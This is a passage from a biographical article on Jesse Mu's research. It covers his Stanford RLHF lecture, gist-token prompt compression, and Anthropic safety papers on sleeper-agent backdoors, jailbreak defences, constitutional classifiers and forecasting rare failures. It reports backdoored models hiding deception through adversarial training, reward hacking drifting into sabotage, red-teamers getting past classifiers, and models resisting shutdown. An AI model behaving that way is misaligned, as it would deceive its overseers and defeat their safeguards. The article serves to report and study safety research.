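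The slides also list reward hacking, made-up facts and the unreliability of preference models, but the remark about a single number appears only in the transcript. The slides include a warning about "AI mis(alignment)" and end with doubts that RLHF can solve every limitation of large language models. The transcript has obvious errors, such as "Percy Leung" for Percy Liang, but it closely matches the slides where the two overlap.

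Mu also discussed ways to reduce the need for human feedback. One was constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a language model criticises and rewrites harmful answers, such as instructions for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. Mu found it "quite exciting" but said, according to the transcript, "We have no understanding of how safe this is". Another was fine-tuning models on their own outputs, for which the slides cite STaR. Mu said it wasn't clear how much models could improve this way. Later reasoning models suggest that they could improve a lot through the broader approach of learning from their own successful attempts.

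According to the transcript, a student asked about jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Mu replied that developers can train a model against a known jailbreak, but that attackers will always come up with a new one, as in cybersecurity. "I think this is a deep problem. I don't have a really clear answer," he said. Mu later worked on jailbreaks at Anthropic.

Stanford continued to use the material. Sharma's *Prompting, Instruction Finetuning, and DPO/RLHF*, a later version of the lecture, draws on Mu's slides and adds imperfect human-written answers as another weakness of instruction fine-tuning. The slides from Stanford (2026) still cover the limits of RL and reward models.

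### Gist tokens: compressing a prompt

Mu was first author of a paper on a more practical problem with assistants. Developers often put the same long instructions before every request, and the model has to process them each time. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) trained models to compress these instructions into a much shorter form.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A mechanism called attention lets the model use information from other tokens as it processes each one, and an attention mask sets which tokens it can use. Mu and his co-authors inserted a special "gist" token between the instruction and the user's input, then changed the mask so that tokens after the gist token could not use any tokens before it.

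Suppose the instruction is "Translate to French" and the input is "the cat". When the model processes "the cat", the mask hides the instruction but not the gist token. The model can translate correctly only if the numbers it calculated at the gist token contain the instruction. Training therefore pushes the instruction into those numbers, which developers can store and reuse. If *t* is the instruction, *x* the input, *y* the response and *G*(*t*) the compressed instruction, the aim is:

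*p*(*y* | *G*(*t*), *x*) ≈ *p*(*y* | *t*, *x*)

The change takes about ten lines of code and requires no more compute than ordinary instruction fine-tuning. The model can also compress instructions it wasn't trained on. The team tested LLaMA-7B and FLAN-T5-XXL and found that a single gist token generally worked about as well as several. The human-written instructions in one test set averaged 26 tokens, so a single gist token compressed them by a factor of 26.

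Gist tokens cut computation by 40% and running time by 4% to 7% compared with processing the full instruction every time. But with models like LLaMA, developers can already store the processed instruction without compressing it. Gist tokens saved only 0.1% of the computation and 1% of the time compared with this common practice. The larger benefit was storage, since each stored token takes about 1 megabyte in LLaMA-7B and a typical instruction shrinks from about 27 megabytes to 1.

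The drop in quality depended on the model. Human judges preferred the compressed LLaMA's responses to those of an uncompressed version 52.3% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. For FLAN-T5 the figure was 40.6%, a clear loss. Details sometimes disappeared. FLAN-T5, choosing from a list of news categories, answered "Culture" instead of "Arts & Culture". LLaMA once repeated a heading for hundreds of tokens. Mu and colleagues advised developers to check that the method was safe and reliable enough for their purpose before using it.

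### The date of the move

Mu joined Anthropic in 2023, probably between February and early October. He introduced himself in the CS224N lecture as a PhD student. The slides link to a news story of 9 February 2023 about a mistake by Google's chatbot, so he probably gave the lecture on or after that day, unless the link was added later. The surviving copy of the slides, dated 6 October 2023, lists him as "Jesse Mu (Anthropic)".

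Other records do not narrow the range. The gist paper gives only a Stanford address, but researchers who have moved often still list the place where they did the work. Mu's home page dates his doctorate to 2023 and describes him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic, without a starting date. dblp lists his first papers with Anthropic colleagues, including *Sleeper Agents*, in 2024, when he was already at the company.

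Mu has given no known public explanation for the move. In the lecture he said he was "especially interested" in getting the benefits of RLHF with less human data, and his first example was Anthropic's constitutional AI. So he was following the company's research before he joined, but he did not mention any plan to work there.

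## Safety research and present role at Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

Mu's papers at Anthropic deal with two dangers. A language model may have learned a harmful behaviour that its developers fail to notice, or someone may trick a normally well-behaved model into giving dangerous help. Three of the five papers have more than 30 authors, so Mu's own contribution is harder to identify than in the Stanford papers.

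### Sleeper Agents: a hidden behaviour that survived training

Safety training is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developers intend. Developers check the result with tests, which a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances could pass. *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, tested whether safety training would remove such behaviour. dblp lists 39 authors, with Evan Hubinger first and Mu third.

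The researchers deliberately trained language models to have a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In a hypothetical example, a model writes sound computer code unless the user mentions a certain company, in which case it writes code with a security flaw.

The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard methods. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) lists these as supervised fine-tuning (on examples of good responses), RLHF and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them.

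None of the methods worked. Adversarial training taught the models to hide the signs of deception while keeping the backdoor. The invented example suggests how this could happen. If training penalises flawed code whenever testers find it, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer writing flawed code or by becoming more precise about when to write it, and testers would see the same improvement in both cases.

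One objection is that the researchers planted the deception, so the experiment can't show that a model would develop it unprompted. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* treats the result as a lower bound on the problem, arguing that if safety training fails when researchers know what they are trying to remove, the outlook is worse for deception that nobody planted. This doesn't quite follow, because a backdoor with a rare trigger may be unusually hard to train away when the trigger hardly ever comes up during safety training. A deceptive habit that arose by itself might show up more often and so be easier to remove.

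Later studies looked at whether such habits do arise. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) followed a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned during RL to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting the tests of its code. As training went on, the model scored higher on measures of deception and sabotaging oversight, while a comparison model scored lower. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic's researchers found a similar drift from cheating to deception and sabotage, although they had given the model hints about how to manipulate rewards. So training can produce deception that nobody asked for, but the cheating in these studies is fairly different from behavior set off by a secret trigger.

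Developers may also be able to detect a backdoor that they can't remove. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in April 2024 that a simple probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal numbers, could detect when a sleeper agent was about to behave dangerously. In January 2026 it concluded from tests that audits before release can catch models trained to sabotage the company openly. Open sabotage should be easier to find than behaviour that appears only after a trigger.

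### A narrow test of jailbreak defences

Mu was also the ninth of 34 authors on *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), which described an attack that worked on most large language models, including Anthropic's.

Blocking a long list of harmful requests is difficult because attackers need to find only one gap. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked whether the task becomes manageable when developers forbid only one thing. They tried to stop models from helping anyone build a bomb while preserving the models' other abilities. Mu was eighth of ten authors and one of six people credited with advising on the research and giving feedback.

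The team counted an attack as successful only if the response gave practical details that went well beyond Wikipedia and were enough to make a lethal device. People judged each attack, and at least two had to agree on borderline cases. An automatic grader would have made the test circular, because a developer could use the same grader as a filter and get a perfect score.

Even by this strict standard, every existing defence failed against at least one kind of attack. The defences included ordinary safety training, extra fine-tuning on 3,725 attacks, and several classifiers that checked the model's responses.

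Wang and colleagues then built a transcript classifier, which reads the request and the response together. A language model works through a checklist, and the system blocks the response if any answer indicates a problem or if the checklist is in the wrong format. The classifier did better than the other defences on many of the tests, but it missed one of 321 known attacks. That attack worked consistently, so anyone who knew of it could reuse it. The team could not make the classifier slightly stricter to catch the attack, because it gave no adjustable score. They blamed the limits of hand-written instructions and suggested fine-tuning the classifier instead.

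### Constitutional Classifiers: from written rules to filters

Anthropic's next system did use fine-tuned classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to block universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all the harmful questions in a subject. They were mainly concerned about people without expertise who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These people would need reliable answers to many questions and could not easily spot a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would be much less useful to them.

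The classifiers learn from artificial examples, which the team produces from written rules:

1. People write a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what to allow and what to block. In the chemistry version, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone acquire restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without training to refuse writes requests in each category, along with responses to them.
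3. The team varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and disguising them as known jailbreaks. Another language model invents new attacks.
4. The team fine-tunes two classifiers on the results and on a large stock of harmless text. One classifier checks the user's input and the other checks the model's output.

If a new danger appears, developers can change the rules and generate new examples without collecting them by hand. The list of permitted subjects matters as much as the list of forbidden ones, because it keeps the classifiers from blocking every mention of chemistry.

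The output classifier has to act before the response is complete. After each token, it estimates the probability that the whole response will turn out to be harmful, and the system stops the response if the estimate passes a threshold. A later, lower estimate can't undo that decision, so in practice the highest estimate so far is the one that counts. But training on the highest estimate from the start can be unstable. The team therefore began with the latest estimate and gradually switched:

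*p* = (1 − *ω*) × latest estimate + *ω* × highest estimate so far

The weight *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. When *ω* is 0.5, a latest estimate of 0.2 and a highest estimate of 0.8 would give a *p* of 0.5.

Mu was third of 43 authors and one of seven who shared equal credit. According to the paper's list of contributions, he was one of six people who led the training of the classifiers. He also worked on automated red teaming (using programs to search for a system's weaknesses), automated evaluations and the project's direction. He and Scott Goodfriend set up access for outside testers and deployed the classifiers for them to attack. Using written rules to train a classifier resembles Mu's doctoral work with captions, but other people are listed as having generated the artificial examples.

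#### What the tests found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so the paper's headline figure is "over 3,000". The testers had to get answers to ten questions about dangerous weapons, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

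None of the testers' 113 reports answered all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the most successful tester answered six across all their reports. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each of ten independent steps has about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting all ten. The researchers used a more elaborate version of this calculation to argue that the classifiers could greatly reduce the danger from long processes, but they called it illustrative.

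The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The testing also exposed weaknesses outside the classifiers. One apparently successful attack relied on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the response. Some of the highest-scoring attacks exploited the automatic grader, which gave points to long answers that were not very useful. This was much like the reward hacking Mu had described at Stanford, except that people rather than a model were exploiting the flaw.

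A later version used smaller classifiers, looser thresholds and a longer list of permitted subjects. It blocked over 95% of 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Running the model with it took 23.7% more compute. The human testers never attacked this version, so their 3,000 hours of testing are evidence only for the prototype.

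#### The successor

The original design did less well in further testing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported that testers had found four jailbreaks that got past a system of this type on all eight questions in a new set, drawing answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The testers reported that each jailbreak took an average of 27 hours to find.

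One problem was that the output classifier had no access to the request, so it could miss a response that looked innocent by itself. The new team replaced the pair with a single classifier that evaluates the response in light of the request, much as Wang's transcript classifier had. Serious weaknesses turned up about half as often, at 0.009 per thousand attempts compared with 0.019, but the new classifier took about 50% more compute to run.

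To save money, the final system first checks every conversation with a probe that reuses numbers the guarded model has already calculated. It sends only suspicious conversations to a more expensive check. Cunningham and colleagues found that this design reduced costs more than 40-fold compared with the single classifier, and roughly 27-fold compared with the older pair. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of conversations. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's.

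Mu did not co-write the successor paper, though Jerry Wei, Mrinank Sharma and several others from the first paper did. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of what it would take to plant a backdoor in one of these classifiers by tampering with its training data, and to hide it from red teamers. A classifier built to prevent misuse can therefore have the same kind of hidden backdoor that *Sleeper Agents* examined.

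### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to predict failures too rare to turn up in a test, which may cover a few thousand requests while a widely used model receives billions. Mu was third of ten authors, after two who shared equal credit.

A language model can respond differently to the same request. The researchers therefore measured the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour. A request with a *p* of 0.001 will probably look safe in a single test, but measuring *p* reveals the risk.

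Much of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level of *p* that only one request in *n* reaches, which is roughly the worst that developers should expect among *n* requests. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a power law:

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* / *n*ᵏ

They estimate the constants *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest requests in the test, then calculate *Q* for a much larger *n*.

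In one experiment, they asked each model whether it would go along with changes that temporarily shut it down. The models answered under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer writes for a particular use, such as a health assistant. Each system prompt served as a request.

Suppose, with invented numbers, developers test 1,000 system prompts. One prompt in 100 gives the model at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of resisting the shutdown, and one in 1,000 gives it at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. In base-10 logarithms, −log *Q* falls from 4 to 3, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies it by 3/4. For 10,000 prompts, −log *Q* would be 2.25, and for 100,000 it would be about 1.69. The last figure is a probability of about 2%, 20 times the level that one prompt in 1,000 reached in the test.

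Small risks also add up. The chance that at least one of *n* requests produces the behaviour is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

With 100,000 requests that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, the result is about 63%, even though no single request looks dangerous.

The team checked its forecasts mainly on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were that accurate, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest ones. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they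 make a model look safer than it is.

On multiple-choice questions about shutdown, power-seeking and similar behaviour, the forecast probability was off by an average of 0.05. The error rose to 0.14 on questions where no system prompt in the test had made the model favour the bad answer. Developers most need a forecast in those cases. The questions were also artificial, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in practice.

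The method assumes that future requests will resemble the ones in the test. Attackers change their approach when a defence blocks them, as Mu had told the Stanford student who asked about jailbreaks, so the forecasts fit ordinary use better than a determined attack. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. Jones and colleagues expected the method to work for billions of requests, but generating that many to check would have cost too much.

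### Present role

Mu's home page gives his title as member of technical staff but doesn't name his team. The copy dates from January 2026, but the text may be older, since it lists none of his 2025 papers. CoCoLab, Goodman's research group at Stanford, still listed Mu at Anthropic in May 2026.

*Constitutional Classifiers* appeared under the name of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which the company introduced in February 2025 to work on risks that arise after a model's release. Mu had a large part in the project, so he probably belonged to the team at that time, although the byline also covers a few authors from outside Anthropic. No known public source confirms his current team.

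As of its last update in December 2025, dblp listed no paper by Mu after February of that year. He may have moved to other work or continued in safety research without publishing it.
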